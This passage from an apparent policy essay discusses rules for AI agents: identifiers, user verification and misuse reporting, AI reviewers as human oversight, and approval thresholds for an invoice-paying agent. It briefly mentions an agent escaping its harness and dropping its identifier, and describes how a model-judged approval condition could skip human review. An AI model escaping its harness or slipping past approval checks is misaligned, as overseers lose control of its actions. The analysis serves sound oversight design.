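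An agent that escapes its harness might stop sending its identifier, as might have happened in the OpenAI test. The identifier would be more reliable if the deployer's network added it to all outgoing traffic, but an agent that found another route to the internet could still avoid it. Criminals would send no identifier or steal one. Identifiers are therefore most useful for accidents involving lawful companies. If nearly all lawful agents carried them, websites could also treat agents without one more cautiously, though at first this would mostly inconvenience companies that had not yet adopted identifiers.

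### Verifying users and reporting misuse

Some developers already verify users voluntarily, but a legal duty would stop others from attracting customers by asking fewer questions. The duty should also cover resellers, because the applicants for the chikungunya grant reached Claude through another company's platform.

Existing reporting duties begin late. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable models must report a serious incident once they can establish a causal link to their system or model. With agents, this link is often hard to establish because several companies' tools may have contributed. An attack that a developer stopped before it did damage would probably not count as a serious incident, even though a report might help other developers recognise the same operator.

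A broader duty would produce many false reports unless the law required a careful investigation first. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, 500 of them used by criminals, and a detector that flags 90% of the criminal accounts and 0.1% of the rest. The detector would flag 450 criminal accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones. If the developer sent every alert to the police, most of the reports would name innocent people. In a country that persecutes journalists or activists, a false report could put someone in danger.

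Verification also excludes some legitimate users, such as independent researchers who have no organisation to vouch for them. It fails when an attacker steals a verified customer's key or runs a downloaded model. Anthropic calls for industry-wide research on linking separate requests without invading customers' privacy, to help developers recognise attacks spread over many small tasks.

Even so, of the six requirements, only this one can identify a hostile operator during an attack. Lawmakers could limit its drawbacks by requiring identification only for sensitive capabilities, and reports only when an investigation has found strong evidence of serious misuse.

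### Could an AI reviewer count as human oversight?

An automated reviewer cannot by itself satisfy a law that requires a person. Article 14 of the EU AI Act refers to oversight by "natural persons", and the GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in certain decisions. Other rules are more flexible. For example, an automated reviewer could be part of the supervisory system that FINRA requires.

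The case for changing the law is that automated reviewers can be much better than people at catching obvious harm. In Anthropic's experiment, the human testers blocked almost nothing that auto mode did not. A regulator that cares only about obvious harm has little reason to require a human reviewer. But auto mode did worse when the danger depended on what the user had agreed to. An automated reviewer built on the same model as the agent might also make the same mistakes.

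If an AI reviewer replaced the human approver, there would be no person to question in court about what they knew or to penalise for carelessness. Someone denied a loan would have nobody to explain their situation to. An employee who sees an agent breaking the law can report it to the authorities, whereas an automated reviewer sends its warnings wherever the company has told it to. Gardhouse and colleagues note that EU law protects whistleblowers who report violations of the AI Act.

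Some of this accountability may be worth losing. A clerk who has two seconds per request cannot fairly be held responsible for the result, and removing the clerk turns attention to the people who chose the reviewer and its settings. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes a regulatory scheme that would shift liability from people in the loop to people outside it.

Jenkins and colleagues list four requirements for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for what happens next. An automated reviewer can have the first two, but its authority and procedures come from an organisation. The law could therefore accept automated review as a safeguard if a named person with the power to change or stop it were responsible for its settings and test results. That person would still need to approve the few actions on the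 fixed list, or assign someone to approve them.

The software that determines when to request human approval needs the same scrutiny. In Cheng and colleagues' example, a language model determines whether the condition for requesting approval has been met. If the model wrongly treated the condition as unmet, no request would appear and nobody could refuse the action. For actions on the fixed list, a simple rule, such as requiring approval above €5,000, is safer.

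### The invoice agent under these requirements

Under the best-supported requirements, the clerk would approve every payment above €5,000 and, to catch split bills, any payment that takes a supplier's monthly total past that sum. This would add some requests to the current 12 a month. The screen would show the invoice, the order, the delivery note and any difference from the account used last time. The software would save a copy under the clerk's own login.

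Smaller payments would wait until noon on the next working day. About nine are made each day, so the clerk could check them each morning and stop any that looked odd before the money left. Most invoices allow weeks for payment, so the delay would cause very little trouble.

Once a month, the software supplier would plant a false invoice. Combined results from many customers would help the company choose its limit. With a €3 check and one fraud in 1,000 payments, the formula gives these values:

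| Share of frauds caught | Smallest payment worth checking |
|---|---|
| 13.6% | About €22,000 |
| 30% | €10,000 |
| 60% | €5,000 |
| 90% | About €3,300 |

The present limit is therefore right only if the clerk catches about 60% of frauds. If tests show that the clerk catches far fewer, the company should first improve the screen or give the clerk more time, because raising the limit would let more fraudulent payments through unchecked.

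An agent identifier would add little, since the bank already knows whose account the money comes from. The developer also wouldn't need to verify the company's identity for such ordinary work. But a good forgery could still deceive the clerk, because the supplier provides the delivery note. Before approving €15,000, the clerk should call the warehouse and ask whether the goods arrived.
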